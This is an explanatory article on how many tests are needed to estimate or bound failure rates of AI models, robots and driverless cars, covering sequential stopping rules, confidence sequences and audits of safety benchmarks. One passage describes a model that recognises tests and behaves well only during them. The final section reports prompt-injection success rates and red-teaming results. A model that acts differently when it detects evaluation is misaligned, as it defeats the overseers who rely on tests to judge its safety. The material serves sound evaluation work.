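At p = 0.01, Huber's scheme needs only 2.5% more tests than would be needed if p were known. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) introduced a method that needs even fewer tests when p is not close to zero.

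Gajek and colleagues' lower bound also limits how much any rule can improve. It implies that, for very small p, every method with this guarantee needs at least about 163/p tests on average. Their proof compares p with two nearby rates. An estimate of p or more would be at least 10% too high if the true rate were p/1.1, and an estimate below p would be more than 10% too low if the true rate were p/0.9. So the method must run enough tests to tell p apart from at least one of these rates. The local bound came from the same kind of argument, but here the number of tests is random.

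### An algorithm that adapts to the variance

Dagum and colleagues also gave a longer algorithm for scores that may vary much less than pass-or-fail results do, such as partial marks. Pradhan and Dagum (1996), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, set it out in three steps:

1. Use the simple rule with a wide margin, such as 50%, to get a rough estimate m of the average score.
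2. Run new tests in pairs and average half the squared difference between the two scores in each pair. This estimates the variance. Let v be the larger of this estimate and εm.
3. Run a number of further tests proportional to v/m² and report their average score.

This algorithm is instance-optimal in the following sense. For every distribution of scores, its average number of tests is at most a constant times the smallest number that any method with the same guarantee could use on that distribution. If the scores have mean μ and variance σ², that number is of order

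max(σ², εμ) ln(2/δ)/(ε²μ²).

Apart from the logarithm, this matches the two terms of the local bound. The σ² term is the number of tests needed for the standard error to fall to εμ, and the other term is the number needed for 1/n to fall to εμ.

For pass-or-fail tests with rare failures, σ² is about p, so the formula is proportional to 1/p and counting failures is already instance-optimal. The longer algorithm only makes the constant worse. With the constants that Wu and Kawai give, it takes about 6,200/p tests for a 10% margin, compared with 1,167/p for the simple rule. Even for scores that hardly vary, it takes about 1,700/μ, so at this margin it always needs more tests than the simple rule. At a 1% margin, it can use about a tenth as many. Two rules that are both optimal up to a constant can therefore need very different numbers of tests.

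### Why an ordinary interval fails under repeated checks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage only if evaluators choose the sample size in advance, but many would find it more natural to watch the interval and stop when it looks good enough.

Suppose a developer publishes a correct failure rate of 10%. An evaluator computes the ordinary 95% interval after every 1,000 tests and stops if it excludes 10%. With one check, the chance of wrongly rejecting the published rate is 5%. With five checks it is about 14%, and with 20 it is about 25%. If the evaluator checks after every test and keeps testing indefinitely, the interval is certain to exclude 10% eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the failure fraction's largest deviation from 10%, measured in standard errors, grows without bound, though very slowly, and so must exceed 1.96.

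Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can end testing too early. Suppose p is 0.01 and the evaluator runs at least 100 tests, then stops once the margin is below 0.01. In 37% of evaluations, none of the first 100 tests fails. The interval then has no width, so the evaluator stops and reports a failure rate of exactly zero. In a planned run of 380 tests, the chance of seeing no failures is only 2%.

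In *On Non-Asymptotic Optimal Stopping Criteria in Monte Carlo Simulations*, Bayer, Hoel and colleagues found that typical stopping rules based on the estimated variance are unreliable, both in theory and in numerical examples. Their replacement rule also uses higher moments, which describe how lopsided and heavy-tailed the results are. It was more reliable and only slightly less efficient. Wu and Kawai cite work showing that stopping too early can reduce coverage even when the data follow a normal distribution exactly.

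### Empirical Bernstein stopping

One solution is to make the interval wide enough to allow for all the checks. Empirical Bernstein stopping does this with an inequality that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the one-sided version. Applying it in both directions gives a margin of

√(2v ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

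where v is now the sample variance. Replacing the true variance with an estimate adds little to the first term, and the second term protects against samples that happen to contain few failures or none.

This margin is valid for one check. For repeated checks, the evaluator can divide the permitted chance of a miss among them, for example by allotting δ/(t(t + 1)) to check t. These shares add up to at most δ, however many checks there are. If the evaluator checks after every test, then by test 10,000 the first term of the margin is 2.3 times as large as with a single check, and the second is 5.2 times as large. Checking only after 2, 4, 8, 16 tests and so on reduces these factors to about 1.5 and 2.2 at test 8,192.

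With the doubling schedule and an absolute margin of 0.01, testing stops after 4,096 tests if about one in 1,000 fails. That is less than half the fixed worst-case number of 9,604. But if half of the tests fail, testing continues until 65,536, nearly seven times the worst-case number. A cap on the number of tests would limit this excess.

For relative error, the evaluator keeps the highest lower limit L and the lowest upper limit U from all the checks so far, and stops once (1 + ε)L is at least (1 − ε)U. The estimate is the average of (1 + ε)L and (1 − ε)U. If p is between L and U, then (1 + ε)L is at most (1 + ε)p and (1 − ε)U is at least (1 − ε)p, so the estimate is between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p.

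*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports that empirical Bernstein stopping significantly outperformed Dagum and colleagues' longer algorithm in simulations. For pass-or-fail tests, though, it has little advantage over counting failures, because p already determines the variance and estimating the variance separately doesn't help. With p = 0.01, a 10% margin and the doubling schedule, empirical Bernstein stopping takes about 262,000 tests, whereas Huber's scheme takes 38,500.

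### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain p. The evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason, planned or not. Dividing δ among the checks is one way to build such a sequence, but other methods give narrower intervals.

For pass-or-fail tests, one method averages the probability of the results over all failure rates from 0 to 1. For each possible rate q, it then divides this average by the probability of the results under q. If q is the true rate, this ratio has a mean of 1 after any number of tests, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains all rates whose ratio is still below 20.

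After n tests with no failures, the ratio is 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ). An evaluator who can stop at any time needs 984 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.01, more than three times the 299 needed by one who fixed the number beforehand.

*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) compared several confidence sequences by using each to decide when an estimate had reached a target relative error and sampling could stop. In five simulated cases, the paper's own sequence needed 14% to 34% fewer samples than the next best. A sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about the same number of samples in every case because it ignores the variance, while the others stopped sooner when the variance was lower.

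### EmpIRE and policies that act over many steps

For a policy that acts over many steps, the difficulty depends on ν, which measures how randomness builds up over the steps and isn't known in advance. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a procedure called EmpIRE, which replaces ν with an estimate from the data. It works in rounds called epochs:

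1. Estimate the value of every state from all the main samples so far, using a method that nearly reaches the local bound.
2. Compare pairs of samples to estimate how much the reward plus the discounted value of the next state varies from sample to sample.
3. Use two smaller, separate sets of samples to estimate how this one-step noise builds up over later steps. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives an estimate ν̂.
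4. Calculate an error bound, which is 2√6 φν̂/√n plus terms that shrink like 1/n. Here φ is a known factor that allows for the chosen method's distance from the ideal.
5. Stop if the bound is below the target error. Otherwise roughly double the number of main samples and repeat.

Khamaru and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the true error is below this bound, and that the bound is at most 13φν/√n plus terms that shrink like 1/n. An evaluator can therefore calculate a valid error bound without knowing ν, and it is only a constant factor larger than if ν were known. The permitted chance that the bound fails halves with each epoch, so the total stays within the limit. Because the data double each time, there are few epochs, and checking repeatedly adds only logarithmic factors to the sample size.

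They tested EmpIRE on the two-state process described earlier, with discount factors γ from 0.9 to 0.99, a target error of 0.1 and 1,000 trials per setting. At the larger discount factors, EmpIRE needed up to roughly 1,000 times fewer samples than the worst-case sample size. The true error was consistently far below the calculated bound, so even these runs went on longer than necessary.

These savings are hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. The worst-case size at γ = 0.99 is about 100 million samples, so a thousandfold saving means stopping after about 100,000. But with the printed constants and 95% confidence, the first epoch alone takes more than 4 million samples. The simulations therefore seem to have used smaller constants. Khamaru and colleagues suggest that evaluators could drop the smaller terms of the bound, but the guarantee doesn't cover that shortened version. EmpIRE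 also has to sample a step from every state, so it can't be used on most language-model agents.

### Policies that never reach the required number of failures

A rule that stops testing after a set number of failures will run forever if the policy never fails. If the failure rate is one in a million, reaching 385 failures takes 385 million tests on average. The evaluator therefore needs to cap the number of tests.

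With a cap of 100,000 tests, the rule usually finishes if p is well above 0.004. If no test fails before the cap, the evaluator gets an upper limit on p of about 0.00003. If ten tests fail, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.00005 to 0.00018, which is useful but much wider than the 10% target. The evaluator should set the cap before testing and divide the permitted 5% chance of a miss between finishing the rule and reaching the cap, since a miss can happen in either case.

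When tests run in parallel, failing runs may take longer to finish than successful ones, for example because an agent gets stuck until it hits a time limit. An evaluator who counts results in the order they arrive would then see too few failures early on. Numbering the tests beforehand and counting them in that order avoids this, but the evaluator must wait for slow runs and ignore any results after the kth failure.

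### Tests that are not independent

The failure count is misleading when failures come in clusters. Suppose each maths template has 50 variants, and a template either fails on all of them or on none. Then 385 failures come from only about eight templates, and the margin of error is about 70% of p instead of 10%.

One solution is to treat each template as a single test whose score is the fraction of its variants that fail. If the evaluator draws templates at random, these scores are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean p, so the rules for bounded scores apply whatever the intracluster correlation is. But the evaluator must keep testing until the scores add up to about 751, which takes about 75,000 templates if p is 0.01. Empirical Bernstein stopping could need fewer templates if the variants within each one fail almost independently, because averaging over 50 variants then greatly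 reduces the variance.

Gajek and colleagues' guarantee also covers some dependent tests. It requires only that each score lies between 0 and 1 and that the next score has mean p, whatever the earlier results were. Importance sampling can satisfy this even if the evaluator keeps changing the proposal distribution in response to earlier failures. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) makes a similar assumption for its bounds on a variance, which remain valid when a stopping rule ends the testing. Variants of one template and neighbouring miles of a test drive don't satisfy the condition, because a failure on one makes a failure on the next more likely.

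Even when the condition holds, the simple threshold can cancel out the benefit of importance sampling. With a defensive mixture that draws 10% of its tests from the original distribution, a weighted result can be as large as 10. Dividing every result by 10 brings the scores into the required range but also reduces their mean to p/10. The rule then takes about 7,500/p tests, ten times as many as with ordinary random testing. To keep any of that benefit, the evaluator needs a rule that adapts to the variance.

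Wu and Kawai describe stopping rules for sequences, such as a long drive, in which observations depend less on each other the further apart they are. The rules test whether observations look independent, skip those that are strongly correlated, and stop once they have collected enough that are effectively independent. They performed well on simulated queues and other time series, but they can't detect dependence in a drive without failures.

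## Showing that a rate is below a limit, and comparing two policies

Many evaluators need to make a decision more than they need an estimate. A developer may want to release a policy only if it fails less than once in 1,000 tests, or may want to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. The number of tests needed to show that a policy's failure rate is below a limit depends on the gap between the rate and the limit. This is easy to show when the rate is far below the limit, but when the rate is just below it, showing this can take more tests than estimating the rate.

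### How the gap sets the number of tests

Let L be the limit, p a true failure rate below it, and δ the permitted chance of approving a policy whose rate is L or higher. Each test provides some evidence about whether the rate is p or L, which we can measure with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A pass adds ln((1 − p)/(1 − L)), a small positive number, and a failure adds ln(p/L), a larger negative one. If the true rate is p, the average amount per test is

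KL = p ln(p/L) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − L)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates.

A valid rule approves a policy with rate L at most a fraction δ of the time. If it nearly always approves a policy with rate p, then approval is at least about 1/δ times as likely at p as at L. The full test results must contain at least as much evidence, on average, as the verdict alone, so their total must average at least about ln(1/δ). Since each test adds KL on average, the expected number of tests is at least about

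ln(1/δ)/KL.

This is another two-point argument, with L as the alternative to p. For a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, it gives the second column of this table:

| True failure rate | Expected tests to show it is below 0.001 | Expected failures in those tests | Tests to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 | no finite number |
| 0.0001 | 4,500 | 0.4 | 3.8 million |
| 0.0005 | 19,500 | 10 | 768,000 |
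| 0.0009 | 580,000 | 520 | 426,000 |

The first row agrees with the exact form of the rule of three. At a true rate of 0.0001, showing that the rate is below the limit takes about 850 times fewer tests than measuring the rate. At 0.0009 it takes more tests than measuring, because the evaluator has to rule out a rate only 11% higher and do so nearly every time. Close to the limit, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests, and no number of tests is enough for a policy exactly at the limit.

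### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald turned this running total into a stopping rule in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test works as follows:

1. Choose a rate p₁ below the limit that the policy might plausibly have.
2. After each pass, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − L)) to the total. After each failure, subtract ln(L/p₁).
3. Approve the policy if the total reaches ln(1/δ), and reject it if the total falls to −ln(1/δ).

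With L = 0.001, p₁ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, the total has to reach about 3. A pass adds 0.0005 and a failure subtracts 0.69, so each failure cancels 1,385 passes. A policy that never fails reaches the threshold after 5,987 tests.

As with confidence sequences, Ville's inequality ensures that Wald's procedure approves a policy with a failure rate of L at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.0005, the procedure needs at most 19,500 tests on average. A fixed-size procedure with the same limits on both kinds of error needs about 31,400 tests, and approves the policy if 22 or fewer of them fail. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for two fixed rates, no procedure with the same error probabilities needs fewer tests on average.

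That result depends on the true rate being one of the two. If the evaluator plans for 0.0005 and the true rate is 0.0001, the test takes about 6,950 tests on average instead of 4,500. If the true rate is above about 0.00072, the running total tends to fall. At 0.0009, the test rejects the policy about 87% of the time even though the policy meets the limit.

The evaluator can avoid choosing p₁ by averaging the likelihood over all rates between 0 and L. The total then tends to rise in the long run for every policy whose failure rate is below the limit. But the test is somewhat longer, and a policy that never fails needs about 4,510 tests instead of 2,995.

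### How much a clean benchmark result proves

Kaur applies similar reasoning to safety benchmarks. The analysis compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable one, usually half as high, and asks how far a result should shift the odds between them. After n tests without a failure, the odds of the elevated rate p shrink by a factor of

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.01, a run with no failures multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the elevated rate is 0.001, the factor is 0.77, so the run barely changes the odds.

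The evaluator can derive the required factor from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The clean run then has to shrink the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 tests for an elevated rate of 0.01, 9,204 for 0.001 and 92,097 for 0.0001.

Kaur also derives a rate below which no feasible benchmark can certify safety. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent tests and the elevated rate is below 0.000014, a clean result can't halve the odds that the policy has the elevated rate. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that evaluators look for other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

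Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.01, a run with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the acceptable rate as a run with one failure. One failure still favours the acceptable rate because the expected number is about five at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate. A single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 0.0027.

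### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then checked whether eight existing evaluation suites have enough tests to keep the chance of a clean run below 5%. At a failure rate of 0.01, this takes 299 tests, and seven of the eight suites have more than that. At 0.001, it takes 2,995 tests, and even the largest suite, SafetyBench, has only 2,100. A model with this lower failure rate would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

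Comparing two models is harder. The evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect that fall 23% of the time, and one using SafetyBench would detect it 59% of the time.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on failure rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't measure the quality of the suites. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so these two suites don't measure harmful answers.

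### Other hypotheses and dependent tests

The boundary at 0.000014 depends on both the acceptable and the elevated failure rates. If the acceptable policy never fails, the same formula gives a boundary of 0.000007. If its failure rate is 90% of the elevated one, the boundary is 0.00007, ten times as high as when it never fails. An ordinary confidence limit, such as the rule of three, doesn't require a second rate.

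Dependence between tests matters more. If all variants of a template pass or fail together, a run with no failures is no stronger evidence than one passed test per template, as in the earlier example of 100 templates. Wald's test has the same weakness because it also multiplies the probabilities of separate results.

In an extreme case, a model recognises tests and behaves well throughout them. Its passes then all have a common cause, and adding prompts doesn't reveal what it would do in deployment. Kaur argues that such strategic behaviour limits how much evidence any number of tests can provide.

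The boundary also assumes that each test has only a small chance of producing a failure. A skilled red-teaming campaign, in which people or other models actively search for failures, can have a much higher chance. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.001. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

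To know which case applies, the evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur found that laboratories often build such unsafe models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The prompts in a campaign build on earlier ones, so a campaign of 100 prompts counts as one test.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

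Driverless cars have now covered about as many miles as one well-known calculation requires to prove that they are safer than people. Kalra and Paddock made the calculation in 2016, in *Driving to Safety*, using a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that matching this rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the clean-run formula when each mile counts as one test.

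At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told Automotive Fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drove those miles while operating a public service.

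The 275 million miles are also enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. If driverless cars cause deaths at half the human rate, Wald's formula gives an average of 1.8 billion miles, or about nine years of driving at Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

More common outcomes take far fewer miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If those rates are right, about 18 million miles would be enough, on average, to show that Waymo's rate is lower. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A difference that large takes about 2.3 million miles to establish.

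These calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly and that the miles are independent and comparable. The figure of 1.09 deaths is a national average, but Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A lower rate of serious injuries also doesn't show that the death rate is lower, unless the two rates fall together.

The calculation predates 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock did not mention similar aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier.

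### Comparing two robot policies

When comparing two policies, the evaluator doesn't know either rate. The alternative hardest to rule out is that both policies have the same rate, somewhere between the two true ones. The formula ln(1/δ)/KL still gives the number of trials per policy if KL is the sum of each rate's divergence from the average of the two.

Robot researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials of each policy, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP for samples this small. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and a permitted chance of error. Before testing begins, STEP works out at which combinations of successes the evaluator may stop:

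1. Divide the permitted error equally among the possible stopping times.
2. For a range of rates that the two policies might share, calculate the chance of reaching each combination of successes without having stopped earlier.
3. Mark as many combinations as possible as stopping points, without exceeding the error permitted so far at any shared rate.
4. Move on to the next trial and repeat.

STEP uses exact probabilities, whereas an older method by Tze Leung Lai uses the normal approximation. STEP also takes advantage of the limit on the number of trials. Methods that allow testing to continue forever have to reserve some of the permitted error for trials beyond that limit, and STEP does not.

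This table compares the number of trials STEP used with the number the formula gives when each policy's final observed success rate is used in place of its true rate. The first three tasks were run on real robots and the rest in simulation.

| Task | Success rates | Permitted error | Formula | Trials per policy with STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 5% | 10 | 8–13 |
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 5% | 17 | 19–23 |
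| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 5% | 340 | undecided after 100 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 1% | 34 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 1% | 170 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 1% | 220 | 225 |

The ranges show that raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 added only a few trials. The size of the gap alone isn't enough to predict how many trials a comparison needs. In the cube-stacking comparison, a difference of 3 percentage points took 225 trials because both rates were close to zero, where results vary little. For the same difference between rates around 50%, the formula gives about 5,100 trials.

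Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, 32% fewer than Lai's method (578) and 29% fewer than a method that allows unlimited testing (554). Wald's test needed 289, but only because Snyder and colleagues gave it the observed success rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

Each stopping time comes from one recorded sequence of trials, and a different order could have changed it. The real-robot trials also repeated a few starting conditions. The towel-folding test used five conditions with ten trials each, so the result is better evidence about those five than about folding towels in general.

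### Partial credit

A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both count as failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to scores between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the total by

1 + ξ(new policy's score − old policy's score),

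where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, this factor averages at most 1, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when it does.

On five simulated tasks, a fixed plan of 200 trials per policy takes 2,000 trials in all. STEP reduced this to 1,280 using only successes and failures, and N-SCORE reduced it to 598 using partial credit. On five real-robot tasks, the fixed plan took 500 trials, STEP 376 and N-SCORE 286. N-SCORE used 70% fewer trials than the fixed plan in simulation and 43% fewer on hardware.

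Most of that saving comes from the partial-credit scores rather than the new method. An older general-purpose method using the same scores needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware. When trials were scored only as successes or failures, STEP remained the most efficient of the practical methods. N-SCORE did better than the older method on some continuous scores, such as reinforcement learning rewards.

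Partial-credit scores also measure something different from success rates, because a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often. On two real-robot tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the scores separated the policies within 36 trials, but 50 trials of each policy were not enough to show a difference in success rates. An evaluator who needs the failure rate therefore can't replace it with a partial-credit score just because the score takes fewer trials.

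### Ranking many policies

Ranking seven policies involves 21 pairs, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction handles this by giving each pair an equal share of the permitted error, which makes every comparison take longer. Once the results have settled a pair, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns that pair's share to the unsettled pairs. It also directs more trials to the policies in those pairs.

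On four policies from RoboArena, a collection of real-robot evaluations, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni. In simulated data, the saving ranged from 8% with five policies to 37% with ten. With twenty policies and up to 5,000 trials of each, both methods left 5 of the 190 pairs unsettled. A very small gap between two policies takes many trials to detect, however the trials are allocated.

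AnyRank can also start from a guess about the ranking, such as one based on simulated video. The guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong, but a good guess may not reduce the number of trials much. On a towel-folding task where the simulation predicted the ranking well, the guess reduced the number only from 204 to 195.

Leaderboards often use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts people's preferences between pairs into a score for each policy. It gives a complete ranking however little data there is. On RoboArena, the version behind the leaderboard put one policy above another, but AnyRank, using more data, ranked them the other way with 90% confidence. This disagreement isn't conclusive, because AnyRank ranked progress scores instead of preferences. But the classical Bradley–Terry ranking also swapped its second and third places when the number of evaluations grew from 2,450 to 5,106,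 which suggests that it had ranked policies too close to separate.

An evaluator who only wants to find the best acceptable policy does not need to determine whether every policy is acceptable. Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, study how to find the policy with the best average result among those that meet a minimum standard in every group of people. In one of their examples, a treatment falls just short of the standard in one group. Proving that it falls short could take an enormous number of tests, but the evaluator can discard it without that proof because its average result is far below that of an acceptable treatment.

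They prove a lower bound of the same form as ln(1/δ)/KL. KL is now the average evidence per test against the alternative that is hardest to rule out among those where a different choice would be correct, with the tests divided optimally among policies and groups. Their algorithm reaches this bound as the permitted error approaches zero.

### Human preferences between models

Evaluators often compare two models on open-ended questions by asking people which answer is better. If people prefer one model with probability 1/2 + g, the divergence from an even split is about 2g², so the number of judgments needed grows as 1/g². *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives this number as 2.63/g² for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If one model wins 56% of comparisons, detecting the difference takes about 731 judgments, not counting ties.

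Some comparisons on public leaderboards are too close to decide with the number of judgments collected. Of 34 pairs in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 judgments, six had a margin g of 0.10 or less. The typical margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect. Margins were this narrow in 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in one of generated code.

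The median margin among the 34 Arena pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 judgments, although the abstract describes small margins as typical of most comparisons. People may have voted more often on pairs with a clear winner, so these pairs may not represent all model comparisons.

Choosing prompts more cleverly often can't reduce the number of judgments needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* proves that when the difference between two models is spread across many types of prompt, sampling each type in proportion to its frequency is as good as any other division, up to a constant factor. Concentrating on certain prompts helps only if they account for most of the difference. A curated benchmark can produce more consistent preferences, though its prompts may not represent what users ask. Win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as on MT-Bench.

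The paper recommends estimating g from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In its example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which is used to calculate the 731 judgments. The 95% margin of error on that win rate is about 14 percentage points, so the models could be equal, or one could be far enough ahead that about 70 judgments would show it. A sequential test avoids basing the whole plan on such a rough estimate, because the evaluator can stop early if the gap turns out to be large.

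## Where worst-case sample sizes remain right

Suppose a company tests a customer-support agent on three tasks. It expects the agent to fail on 10% of complaints, 1% of refunds and 0.1% of password resets, and it can run 30,000 tests. A plan based on those expected rates gives most of the tests to password resets, where the failure rate is hardest to measure, but its estimates can be very inaccurate if the expected rates are wrong. A worst-case sample size doesn't depend on the expected rates, and it is still the better choice for some purposes.

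### Dividing 30,000 tests among three tasks

With n tests, the estimate of a failure rate p has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). To make this error equal on every task, the company has to run tests in proportion to (1 − p)/p, which is 9 to 99 to 999 here.

| Task and expected rate | Equal split | Relative standard error | Split by difficulty | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
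| Complaints, 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 240 | 19% |
| Refunds, 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 2,680 | 19% |
| Password resets, 0.1% | 10,000 | 32% | 27,070 | 19% |

If the expected rates are right, no other split makes the largest of the three relative errors smaller.

Suppose the true failure rate for password resets is only 0.01%. The 27,070 tests then produce 2.7 failures on average, with a 7% chance of producing none. The relative standard error is 61%. Knowing the true rate beforehand would hardly have helped, because the best split of 30,000 tests still gives a relative standard error of 58% on every task. Bringing it back down to 19% takes about 274,000 tests.

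The split reduces precision more when a supposedly easy task turns out to be hard. If complaints really fail 1% of the time, 240 tests give a relative standard error of 64%, compared with 10% under the equal split.

A design effect of 5 multiplies every relative standard error by √5. Splitting the tests by difficulty then gives a relative standard error of 43% on each task, and splitting them equally gives 7%, 22% and 71%. Getting back to 19% on each task takes 150,000 tests. If the company can't estimate the correlation, the only safe sample size is still the number of clusters.

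The best split also depends on what the company wants to know. If the three tasks are equally common, the overall failure rate is 3.7%, and complaints cause 90% of the failures. Splitting by difficulty measures this overall rate with a relative standard error of 17%, compared with 2.9% for the equal split. Neyman allocation does best, at 2.2%. It reverses the order of the split by difficulty, giving about 20,900 tests to complaints, 6,900 to refunds and 2,200 to password resets.

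With an equal split, each task gets more than the 9,651 tests required for a worst-case margin of one percentage point, so each 95% margin is at most one point whatever the failure rates are.

### Guarantees for many tasks at once

A 95% interval for each task doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole set. If the tasks are independent, three such intervals all contain their true rates about 86% of the time, and 20 all do about 36% of the time.

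With the Bonferroni correction for 100 tasks, each interval needs 99.95% confidence, which raises the worst-case size for a one-point margin from 9,604 to about 30,300 tests per task. The correction raises local sizes by the same factor, so it alone isn't a reason to prefer worst-case sizes.

Local sample sizes become risky when they are based on many small pilots. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a failure rate of 3% and gets a pilot of 100 tests. About five pilots will find no failures, and a planner who treats those failure rates as zero will stop testing the five tasks. The chance of this error is about 5% for any one task, so it is almost certain to occur in at least one of the 100.

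The company can avoid this with the two-stage design described earlier, using upper limits that hold for all the tasks together. With the same 1% and 4% shares of the permitted error, if a pilot of 100 tests finds no failures, the upper limit on the task's failure rate is 8.8%. The task then needs about 10,100 more tests, a third of the worst-case number.

Results from related tasks can further reduce the number of tests needed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which results on one kind of task, such as coding in Python, also inform the estimate for a related one, such as coding in C++. Pooling results this way pulls the estimate for a task with an unusually high failure rate towards the average, which is a problem if the guarantee has to hold for every task.

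### Sizes published before testing

A regulator or a customer may have to publish the number of tests before knowing which policies it will assess. A local sample size is awkward here because it depends on an assumed failure rate, and a developer would benefit from arguing for a convenient one.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of an acceptance rule for a service that handles billing disputes. The customer accepts the service only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The smallest test that can meet this rule is 119 conversations without a severe failure.

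A published sample size can be valid for every service and still fail many good ones. Requiring 119 conversations would protect the customer, since a service at the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. But a service with a severe failure rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail 70% of the time. With about 470 conversations and up to six severe failures allowed, that service would pass about 80% of the time.

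A better solution is to publish a stopping rule and a cap on the number of tests. Anyone can check afterwards whether the evaluator followed the rule, and easy cases finish early. A fixed worst-case number still makes sense if the evaluator has to book human graders or laboratory time in advance. In either case, the evaluator should publish the rule but not the questions, because a developer who knows the questions can train on them.

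### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the task distribution. Attackers look for inputs that fail and try again after each refusal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

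Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If all attempts were equally likely to work, the rate per attempt would be 0.6%. If some attacks always worked and the rest never did, it would be 8.5%. Measuring the rate per attempt to within 10% of its value takes about 65,000 tests in the first case and 4,100 in the second.

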